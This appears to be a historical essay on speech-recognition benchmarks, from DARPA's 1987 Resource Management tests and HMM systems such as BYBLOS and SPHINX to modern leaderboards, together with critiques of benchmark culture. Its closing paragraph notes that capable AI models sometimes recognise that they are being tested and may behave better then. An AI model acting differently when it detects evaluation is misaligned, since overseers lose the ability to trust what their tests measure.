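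In Baumann's 1987 volume, Roucos and Dunham of BBN compared this approach with plain HMMs and with their own new method, the stochastic segment model. An HMM treats each 10-millisecond label as independent of the others once the state is known, which is false of speech. The segment model stretches or shrinks a whole phone to ten samples and scores them together. In principle it could capture how the beginning of a phone relates to its end, but BBN had too little training speech to estimate those relationships and had to leave them out.

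The test used 350 words from an electronic-mail task, with no grammar. Three men each provided 15 minutes of training speech, and the test had 30 sentences. Roucos and Dunham accepted homophones as correct.

| Model | Words correct | Insertions | WER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain HMMs | 76% | 7.7% | about 32% |
| Segment models | 83% | 3.7% | about 21% |
| HMMs for phones in context | 88% | 2.5% | about 15% |

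The segment model clearly outperformed the plain HMM but did worse than the context-dependent HMMs, which used about 2,000 models compared with its 61. Roucos and Dunham suggested that segment models would also improve with context, but they didn't yet have the data to test this.

### BYBLOS, SPHINX and the RM scores

BYBLOS had its first formal test on RM in March 1987. With the word-pair grammar, it recognized 89.9% of the words from four speakers recorded in Texas and 98.2% from two of BBN's own speakers. Without a grammar, the figures were 65% and 87%. Schwartz and colleagues thought that BBN's speakers had probably spoken more carefully, and concluded that some instruction for users could help as much as a better algorithm. In the live test that September, three speakers each recorded about 18 minutes of usable training speech. BYBLOS then got 4.4% of Commander Sears's words wrong, 5%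 of David Pallett's, and 12% of Tice DeYoung's.

Pallett's account of the 1987 tests gives no scores for ANGEL. *An overview of the SPHINX speech recognition system* (Lee, Hon and Reddy, 1990) reports word accuracies for Kai-Fu Lee's SPHINX of 71% with no grammar (perplexity 997), 94% with the word-pair grammar (perplexity 60) and 96% with a bigram grammar (perplexity 20). The bigram grammar also estimated how likely each kind of word was to follow another.

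SPHINX was speaker-independent, and it was tested on 15 speakers whose voices were not in its training data. Lee and colleagues pooled similar triphones into "generalized triphones", so that each had enough training speech, and gave function words their own phone models. The test had 150 sentences, according to *CMU SPHINX Tests (Prior to May 1988)* from the Linguistic Data Consortium, which distributes the RM recordings. Lee trained the system on 40 sentences from each of 105 speakers, 25 of whom came from the part of the corpus reserved for evaluation. The standard training set of June 1988 had 72 speakers.

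The table gives the main scores as word error rates:

| Test | System | Speakers | Word-pair grammar | No grammar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March 1987 | BYBLOS | 4, dependent | 10.1% | 35% |
| October 1987 | BYBLOS | 8, dependent | 7.5% | 32% |
| Lee's test, reported April 1988 | SPHINX | 15, independent | 6% | 29% |
| June 1988 | BYBLOS | 12, dependent | 3.4% | 16.2% |
| February 1989 | BYBLOS | dependent | 2.9% | 15.3% |
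| Reported 1989 | SPHINX | independent | 4% | 18% |
| June 1990 | SPHINX | independent | 4.3% | 19.9% |

The rows are not strictly comparable, because the test sentences changed each time. Lee also counted homophones as correct when he used no grammar, which BBN could not do in 1987. Still, SPHINX did about as well on speakers it had not been trained on as BYBLOS had done a few months earlier on speakers it had. SPHINX's result is more impressive because, according to Schwartz and colleagues, speaker-independent systems usually made two to three times as many errors as speaker-dependent ones.

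Later gains came from refining the same kind of model. In 1989 Lee, Hon and Hwang added models of how sounds change across word boundaries (*Recent Progress in the SPHINX Speech Recognition System*). Huang, Alleva and colleagues then added features that captured how the sound changed over time (*Improved Hidden Markov Modeling for Speaker-Independent Continuous Speech Recognition*). They reported significantly fewer errors, although their score on the June 1990 test looks no better than the 1989 score. Refinements did not always help. BBN's smoothing cut the word-pair error rate from 3.4% to 2.7% on the June 1988 test, but raised it from 2.9% to 3.1% on the February 1989 test.

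Other laboratories took up HMMs. SRI's DECIPHER combined them with its research on how people pronounce words. MIT's SUMMIT, the main exception, still divided speech into segments and measured features of each, but it learned to classify them from training data instead of relying on handwritten decisions. AT&T's Bell Laboratories, where speech recognition had halted after Pierce's letter, also tried HMMs on DARPA's task. *Acoustic Modeling of Subword Units for Large Vocabulary Speaker Independent Speech*, by Bell's Lee, Rabiner and colleagues, reported that by 1989 several speaker-independent systems could recognize 90 to 95% of the words at a perplexity of about 60. It listed HMMs among the reasons.

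By then RM was becoming too easy. An error rate of 3% on about 2,500 words is only 75 errors, which Schwartz and colleagues warned was too few to be statistically reliable. When they also tested BYBLOS with the word-pair grammar on independent sentences, its error rate was 22%, partly because the grammar forbade some of the word pairs people used. A statistical grammar, which made unfamiliar pairs unlikely but not impossible, brought the rate down to 10%. RM testing continued nonetheless, and the LDC lists further rounds in February 1991 and September 1992.

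### Did the tests select HMMs?

HMMs were already ahead when the tests began. IBM had been working on them since the 1970s, and *Natural Language Parsing as Statistical Pattern Recognition*, a 1994 thesis, credits IBM and the company Verbex with recognizing their value for speech. At BBN, the decisive experiment came in 1985, more than a year before Texas Instruments finished recording the RM sentences. On a 334-word electronic-mail task with three speakers, models for phones in context raised accuracy from 76% to 90% without a grammar, and from 94% to 98.2% with a grammar of perplexity 31. Carnegie Mellon had supplied the example sentences and original dictionary for this task, so the two laboratories were informally sharing a problem before DARPA required it.

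BBN's head start also gave it a large part in designing the test. Its BYBLOS was the only complete system in the program during the early trials. Schwartz and colleagues write that BBN "inherited the task of specifying and trying standard test conditions" because its system was the first to produce reasonable results. BBN wrote the sentences and the standard grammar, and helped specify the corpus. A laboratory that trained its models on 300 sentences per speaker would naturally ask for plenty of training speech, though nothing suggests that BBN rigged the test.

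That kind of data suited HMMs much better than rules. Training an HMM on more recordings improved it but took more computer time, whereas at Carnegie Mellon more recordings gave experts more pictures to sort. The program also supported phonetic research by paying for TIMIT, a collection of recordings with phone labels, but its regular tests scored systems on words.

Frequent scoring also rewarded laboratories that could run many experiments. A group that had to redraw its decision boundaries by hand could hardly have kept up with them. In early 1988 BBN rewrote BYBLOS for workstations that ran the programs about ten times as fast. BBN also added new measurements of the sound and tuned the system's settings on parts of the training data and on the October 1987 test, and the error rate fell by half.

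The tests and meetings also helped methods spread. BBN had found, to its surprise, that BYBLOS did best with just one pronunciation per word, because its phone models already captured most of the variation. Other groups were listing perhaps ten. On BBN's advice, Carnegie Mellon removed the alternative pronunciations from SPHINX, and its performance "improved dramatically". Jelinek had warned in 1986 that laboratories would resist methods invented elsewhere, but here a common score made it easy to see that BBN was right.

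On balance, the tests confirmed BBN's choice of HMMs and helped persuade other laboratories to adopt them. It is harder to say how much the tests drove the change at Carnegie Mellon. Lee had SPHINX working in 1987, the year of ANGEL's first test, so the laboratory was already developing ANGEL's replacement before a series of poor scores could have forced it to.

### The cost of always lowering the error rate

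By the mid-1990s some researchers thought that the pursuit of lower error rates had become an obstacle to progress. Bourlard (1995), in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, argued that years of tuning had brought the leading systems to a local minimum, where small changes made them worse even if a very different design might eventually be much better. Almost any sufficiently new approach would therefore raise the error rate at first, and researchers who judged ideas by that rate would discard it. In one of his examples, an idea that eventually succeeded had at first raised the error rate to 130%.

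Bourlard, Hermansky and Morgan (1996) made the case at greater length in *Towards increasing speech recognition error rates*, published in the journal *Speech Communication*. Jelinek (1996), a leader of the IBM work that had helped to establish the statistical approach, replied in the same issue with *Five speculations (and a divertimento)*.

BBN's segment model fits Bourlard's description well. It beat HMMs when neither used context, but a practical recognizer had to compete with the HMM version that used context and already had 2,000 models. *Statistical Modeling in Continuous Speech Recognition (CSR)* (2013), an invited talk, describes an HMM system with a word error rate of 38.6% on the March 2000 Hub5 test. A long series of refinements, including larger phone contexts and the combination of four models, cut this to 25.4%, and no other architecture came close. Yet the talk also lists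 assumptions that researchers knew to be wrong, such as that successive slices of sound are independent, and calls them extremely resistant to improvement. A new method would have had to match all the refinements to HMMs before any advantage showed in its score.

Researchers got around this by combining neural networks with HMMs. Bourlard and Morgan, in *Hybrid HMM/ANN Systems for Speech Recognition*, describe networks that estimate the probabilities of the sounds in each state, while the HMM still handles timing and the search for words. Cohen, Franco and colleagues added networks to SRI's HMM recognizer and, in *Integrating Neural Networks into Computer Speech Recognition Systems*, report better accuracy and simpler models. Morgan later worked on a hybrid for broadcast news, described in *Reducing errors by increasing the error rate*, whose title was a reply to the old complaint.

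Hybrids remained a minority approach until the early 2010s, when larger networks, more data and faster processors made them clearly better. Later systems dropped the HMM altogether. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* (2021) reports that the best systems had by then made fewer word errors than humans for several years on the two most-studied benchmarks, one of them the Hub5 test from 2000. Bourlard was right that a better idea could spend years looking no better than the old one, although a shortage of computing power probably caused much of the delay. Word error rate had entrenched HMMs, and it gave researchers a clear reason to abandon them once the networks were good enough.

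## From speech tests to benchmarks across AI, 1989–2026

By 1990 the best recognizers made too few errors on Resource Management for the test to show much further progress. *Speech recognition by machines and humans* (Lippmann, 1997) reports that the best error rate with the word-pair grammar fell from roughly 20% to 3.6% over about four years. That was still some 30 times the error rate of a person who listened to 300 of the test sentences and missed only 3 of 2,561 words, or about 0.1%.

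### Harder speech

DARPA responded with the Air Travel Information System (ATIS) tests, in which people asked for flight information in their own words instead of reading from a screen. *History of DARPA speech recognition benchmark* reproduces a NIST chart of benchmark tests from 1988 to 2003, which range from read speech through spontaneous queries to telephone conversations and broadcasts.

For read speech, DARPA replaced RM with sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. RM had not supported laboratories working on noise, unfamiliar microphones or new speakers, so a committee from the laboratories designed a test with a "hub" and "spokes", which 11 groups first took in November 1993. In *The Hub and Spoke Paradigm for CSR Evaluation*, Kubala, Bellegarda and colleagues describe the hub, which was the required part. Its main version used a 64,000-word vocabulary, and each laboratory ran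 it twice. On the first run, the laboratory could use any training material. On the second, it had to use about 62 hours of specified speech and a standard trigram grammar with a perplexity of about 160, so that any difference in scores came from how well each system modeled sound.

The nine spokes were optional, and each came with its own controls. For one spoke, the organizers recorded speech simultaneously through the standard microphone and one of ten others, including telephones and lapel microphones. Each laboratory then ran its system on both recordings, with its microphone correction switched on and off. The four scores made it possible to measure separately how much the microphone hurt recognition and how much the correction helped. Another spoke used articles from the *San Jose Mercury*, which no system could have trained on. No laboratory attempted that spoke in 1993, so the results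 did not show how well systems built around one newspaper worked on another.

Later tests on business news, which extended the *Journal* material, showed that good scores depended on the microphone. In 1995 the best system got 6.6% of words wrong with a close-talking microphone and about 24% with a cheap one, even after adapting to the change.

Switchboard was harder still. It consists of telephone conversations between strangers on an assigned topic, with false starts and half-finished sentences, whereas RM had used careful readers in a quiet booth. At first, a recognizer that was among the best on the *Wall Street Journal* got about 67% of the words in Switchboard wrong. By 1996, more training data and better modeling had reduced the rate to 40–43%. To test how much of the difficulty came from the way people talk, Mitch Weintraub, a researcher at SRI, had people hold similar conversations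 and then read the transcripts aloud. The recognizer got 52.6% of the words wrong in the conversations and 28.8% in the readings. The words were the same, so the manner of speaking accounted for nearly half of the errors in the conversations.

Lippmann collected the best machine and human scores of the time:

| Material | Machine WER | Human WER |
|---|---|---|
| RM, word-pair grammar | 3.6% | 0.1% |
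| RM without a grammar (humans heard nonsense sentences) | 17% | 2% |
| *Wall Street Journal* sentences in loud car noise | 12.8% | about 1% |
| Business news, close-talking microphone | 6.6% | about 0.4% |
| Business news, cheap microphone | about 24% | 0.8% |
| Switchboard | 43% | 4% |

The second row is evidence against Pierce's old argument that people hear little and guess the rest. Listeners got 98% of the words right in sentences such as "The cuff golf told the hold dice", where they couldn't use the meaning to guess. Much of the listeners' advantage over machines therefore came from hearing the sounds themselves.

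DARPA's funding for speech research declined in the late 1990s, according to Speech Technology's *What's New in Government-sponsored Speech Recognition Research*, but the tests continued. Broadcast news added music, studio guests and reporters on bad lines. It also came with closed captions, which researchers could use as rough transcripts for training. Appen's *Where does the data come from?* describes how an IBM team trained on the captions that seemed reliable. In 2004, using ten times as much training data as before, IBM reached an error rate of 16.1% on the previous year's telephone speech test, where the best system had scored 20.4% that year.

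### "Human parity" and the present state of speech recognition

In 2016 Microsoft's researchers announced that their system transcribed Switchboard conversations as accurately as professional transcribers. Xuedong Huang, who had worked on SPHINX and by then led Microsoft's speech research, cautioned in Xconomy's *The Journey to a Machine That Transcribes Speech as Well as Humans* (2016) that people talk differently to a computer than to another person, and that machine understanding was "far from being solved". The project's page, *Human Parity in Speech Recognition*, calls parity a moving target and lists meetings, talk among friends and distant microphones as work still to do.

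The human error rate was also uncertain. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* notes that estimates vary considerably for CallHome, the other set of telephone calls in the same test. In one study, the best of three professional transcribers got 6.8% of the words wrong, and the three differed by nearly two points, so a machine at 7.5% would have beaten one and lost to another. The human error rate also depends on how much effort goes into the transcription. In the 1995 microphone tests, individual listeners averaged 1.9% errors, but a majority vote among three of them cut this to 0.5%. A laboratory's claim of parity therefore depends on which human baseline it chooses.

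Researchers now compare systems mainly on public leaderboards. *Open ASR Leaderboard* (Srivastav, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) ranked 64 systems in October 2025 on English speech, including audiobooks, meetings, parliamentary speeches and corporate earnings calls. The best system had an average error rate of 5.63%. By spring 2026 an IBM model had reached 5.33%, according to the website gmagazine. Others have since gone lower, and less than a percentage point separates the leaders.

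Differences that small are little help in choosing a system. In the October ranking, an Nvidia model in fifth place had an error rate 0.42 points higher than the winner's but ran eight times as fast. ElevenLabs' Scribe came twelfth on short recordings and first on long ones, with an error rate of 4.33%. On Portuguese, Scribe got 22.8% of the words wrong, while several competitors were near 5%. The scoring software deletes fillers such as "uh" and "mhm" before it counts errors, which suits most users but removes part of what makes conversation hard to transcribe.

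An average like this also gives little information about how well a system handles accents or noise. The leaderboard includes earnings calls chosen for their variety of accents, but it averages their results into the overall score. In October 2025, speech recorded at a distance was still only a planned addition. In *Evaluating Speech-to-Text Systems with PennSound*, Wright, Liberman and colleagues (2025) instead tested commercial and open systems on nearly ten hours of recordings drawn at random from an archive of poetry readings and discussions. They used this archive because its mix of voices and recording conditions resembles that of many other untranscribed collections.

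Some errors also matter far more than others. *The History of Speech Recognition to the Year 2030* cites an experiment with commands made up of "call" and a name. Giving the recognizer the user's contact list raised the share of names it caught from 2.4% to 73.5%. Names are a small part of all speech, so this gain might barely show in a general error rate, even though the command is useless if the recognizer misses the name.

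### How the method left speech

A common task needs recordings that every participant can obtain. The Linguistic Data Consortium, founded in 1992 at the University of Pennsylvania, took over much of the work of supplying them. According to AI Magazine (2020), the consortium grew out of Liberman's earlier efforts to provide shared data for DARPA's programs and others. Cieri, Fiumara and colleagues (2020) count 96 of the consortium's new collections in a little over two years.

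The method passed from speech to written language partly through meetings. From 1989 to 1994, DARPA ran a joint Speech and Natural Language Workshop that brought speech engineers together with computational linguists, who had mostly worked with rules. In *Divination Engines* (reviewed by Green, 2026), the historian Xiaochang Li treats these workshops as one of two turning points. The other is IBM's Candide project, which used statistics to translate French into English, although none of the researchers spoke French. Within about a decade, statistical methods had spread throughout computational linguistics, along with common tasks.

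*AI and the Everything in the Whole Wide World Benchmark* (Raji, Bender and colleagues, 2021) names the main successors. In the Message Understanding Conferences, software extracted specified facts from written reports. In the Text REtrieval Conferences (TREC), run by NIST, search systems looked for relevant documents in a shared collection. The FERET face-recognition program followed in 1993. NIST reported that before FERET, only a few face-recognition algorithms had been tried on any common set of images, so nobody could make an informed comparison between algorithms.

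The link to today's AI leaderboards is looser, because benchmarking in machine learning also had other sources. Computer buyers had used benchmark programs to compare machines since the 1960s, and the University of California, Irvine, opened a public repository of machine-learning datasets in 1987, the year of the first RM trial. ImageNet, a huge collection of labeled photographs, and GLUE, a set of language tests from 2018 used to compare early language models, drew on all of these practices, but neither was a DARPA assignment. Koch and Peterson (2024), in *From Protoscience to Epistemic Monoculture*, describe how conferences and then companies such as Netflix began to run competitions without DARPA or NIST.

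The statistician David Donoho, whose account Raji and colleagues follow, defines the common task by three parts: public training data, a set of competitors, and a referee who scores their entries. Sears's program also required contractors to explain their methods to one another, a requirement that few leaderboards have kept. The Open ASR Leaderboard, for example, lists closed commercial systems with a score and no description of how they are built.

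### What its defenders credit it with

The case for the method comes largely from people who took part. Church (2017), in *Emerging trends*, argues that after Pierce's attacks no other kind of speech and language program could have found funding in America. That is plausible for speech, which had a bad reputation, but less so for AI in general, since DARPA was then spending heavily on the rest of Strategic Computing. Koch and Peterson quote a history of that program, according to which managers judged projects partly by how nervous the speakers looked.

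The claim that benchmarks made the field easier to enter has better support. According to the abstract of a 2011 talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science, benchmark testing began as insurance against fraud but mattered most because it let newcomers in and sped up communication. Two laboratories took part in the RM trial in 1987, and 11 took the *Wall Street Journal* test in 1993. Notes on Church's article *Emerging trends* add that many groups joined without funding because they had come to value taking part so highly. A newcomer with the recordings and the scoring software could find out in an afternoon whether an idea worked. Church recalls that researchers went from being tested twice a year to testing themselves every hour.

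Fast, trusted scores can also help an unpopular idea gain acceptance. Church and Liberman (2021), in *The Future of Computational Linguistics*, report the view that researchers were slow to accept neural networks because they had no way to check whether the idea was any good, and conclude that shared benchmarks helped. The best example is the 2012 ImageNet competition, where a neural network called AlexNet beat every other entry by more than ten percentage points. AlexNet was similar in design to a network from 1989 but much larger. Many researchers had dismissed such networks and would have been hard to persuade without a result like that.

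Defenders of benchmark testing have no comparison showing how fast progress would have been without it. Computers became vastly faster and data became plentiful over the same decades, so falling error rates do not show how much the tests contributed. Face recognition before FERET is about the nearest thing to a control, but it shows only that people could not compare systems, not that progress was slower.

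### Narrower methods

Koch and Peterson accept that benchmarks sped up AI research but argue that they also narrowed it. If a paper's worth depends on beating the best score, the safest plan is to make small changes to the best existing system. Their evidence comes from interviews and an estimate of how often researchers published on different techniques between 1993 and 2018. Papers on neural networks multiplied from 2013, while work on the alternatives stayed roughly level and so shrank as a share of the field. A Principal Scientist at Apple told them that adding data and computing power was "the path of least resistance".

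Koch and Peterson's own chronology complicates their argument that benchmarks narrowed the field. Benchmarks had been in place for about 25 years before 2013, and decision trees, support vector machines, Bayesian models and neural networks were each prominent at some point in that time. The field narrowed when graphics processors and very large datasets gave one family of methods an advantage the others could not match. They recognize this, and argue that benchmarks mattered because they rewarded accuracy alone, not whether a model was easier to explain or cheaper to train. That seems right, but it makes benchmarks one of several causes, and Koch and Peterson's data cannot separate the effects of each.

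Their account of the first speech tests is less reliable. They say BBN's hidden Markov model (HMM) narrowly beat Carnegie Mellon's rule-based system in a 1987 contest, then beat the same approach decisively the next year. But the two laboratories took different tests in March 1987, and by the next spring Carnegie Mellon had its own HMM system. By describing a clean experiment that settled the matter, they make benchmark testing, the method they set out to criticize, look more conclusive than it was.

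Li's deeper objection, in Green's summary, is that statistical methods won in language research less because they worked best than because they produced the kind of system that was easiest to test. The argument has some merit. Tests that make a program choose one answer for ambiguous material favor methods that estimate which answer is most probable, while a theory of grammar might explain a great deal about language without producing a score. The argument is weaker for speech recognition itself, where users wanted a correct transcript.

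### Scores that stand for too much

Raji and colleagues object to treating a benchmark as a measure of something general, such as "language understanding". They do not object to the original common tasks, which were narrow and practical. Their concern is construct validity, or whether a test measures what it is supposed to measure. They argue that GLUE and ImageNet are collections of whatever tasks and pictures were available, and that no theory of language or vision justifies the selection. They repeat a complaint from the computer scientist Kiri Wagstaff that many researchers had competed to classify the irises and mushrooms in the Irvine repository, with no visible effect on botany or mycology.

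The position paper argues from cases, and the speech results supply some of the measurements it lacks. The results also suggest that its criticism applies to narrow tasks too. Even for the seemingly single task of transcribing speech, the 1995 business-news error rate more than tripled when the microphone changed.

For *More than Marketing?* (2024), Hardy, Reuel and colleagues interviewed 19 people in the United States who had used benchmarks at work or decided against it. Academics mostly found benchmarks good enough for tracking research. People who built products or advised on policy often did not, and several wrote their own tests. Benchmark scores could rule a model out but did not get one adopted. The sample is small, but an earlier study cited in the paper supports their doubts. It found that none of five AI tools in use at an American hospital matched the accuracy measured on expert-labeled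 data.

Kogkalidis and Chatzikyriakidis (2025) go further in *On Tables with Numbers, with Numbers*, arguing that the tables of scores that fill computational linguistics papers are largely irrelevant to knowledge about language, and that producing them harms the environment and favors the rich. But a field that gave up scores would need another way to settle disputes, and the experience of speech research before 1986 suggests that one would be hard to find.

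Reusing a test set can also make systems look better than they are. NBS held back its evaluation recordings, whereas machine-learning researchers put their test sets on the internet and used them repeatedly. If a system gets 5% of the words wrong on a 10,000-word test, and errors are independent, the standard error is about 0.22 points. If a laboratory then tries 100 equally good variants, with independent results, and reports the best, the winner would be expected to look about 2.5 standard errors, or 0.55 points, better than it is. That is more than the gap between first and fifth place on the October 2025 speech leaderboard. Real variants share most of their errors, so the true distortion is smaller, but its size can't be determined from a leaderboard.

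The most popular benchmarks still rank models reliably, although by this reasoning they should have become worthless. *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks* says of them, "They shouldn't have worked and, yet, they did." Its publisher, the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems' *Science of Machine Learning Benchmarks* project, treats the reason as an open research question.

### Models that recognize a test

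RM's organizers worried about laboratories that had seen the test sentences, but they could assume that a recognizer could not detect that it was being tested. That assumption no longer holds for the most capable AI models, whose output sometimes includes statements that the current task may be a test. A model that detects signs of a test may behave better than it would in ordinary use, and keeping the test data secret does not prevent this.
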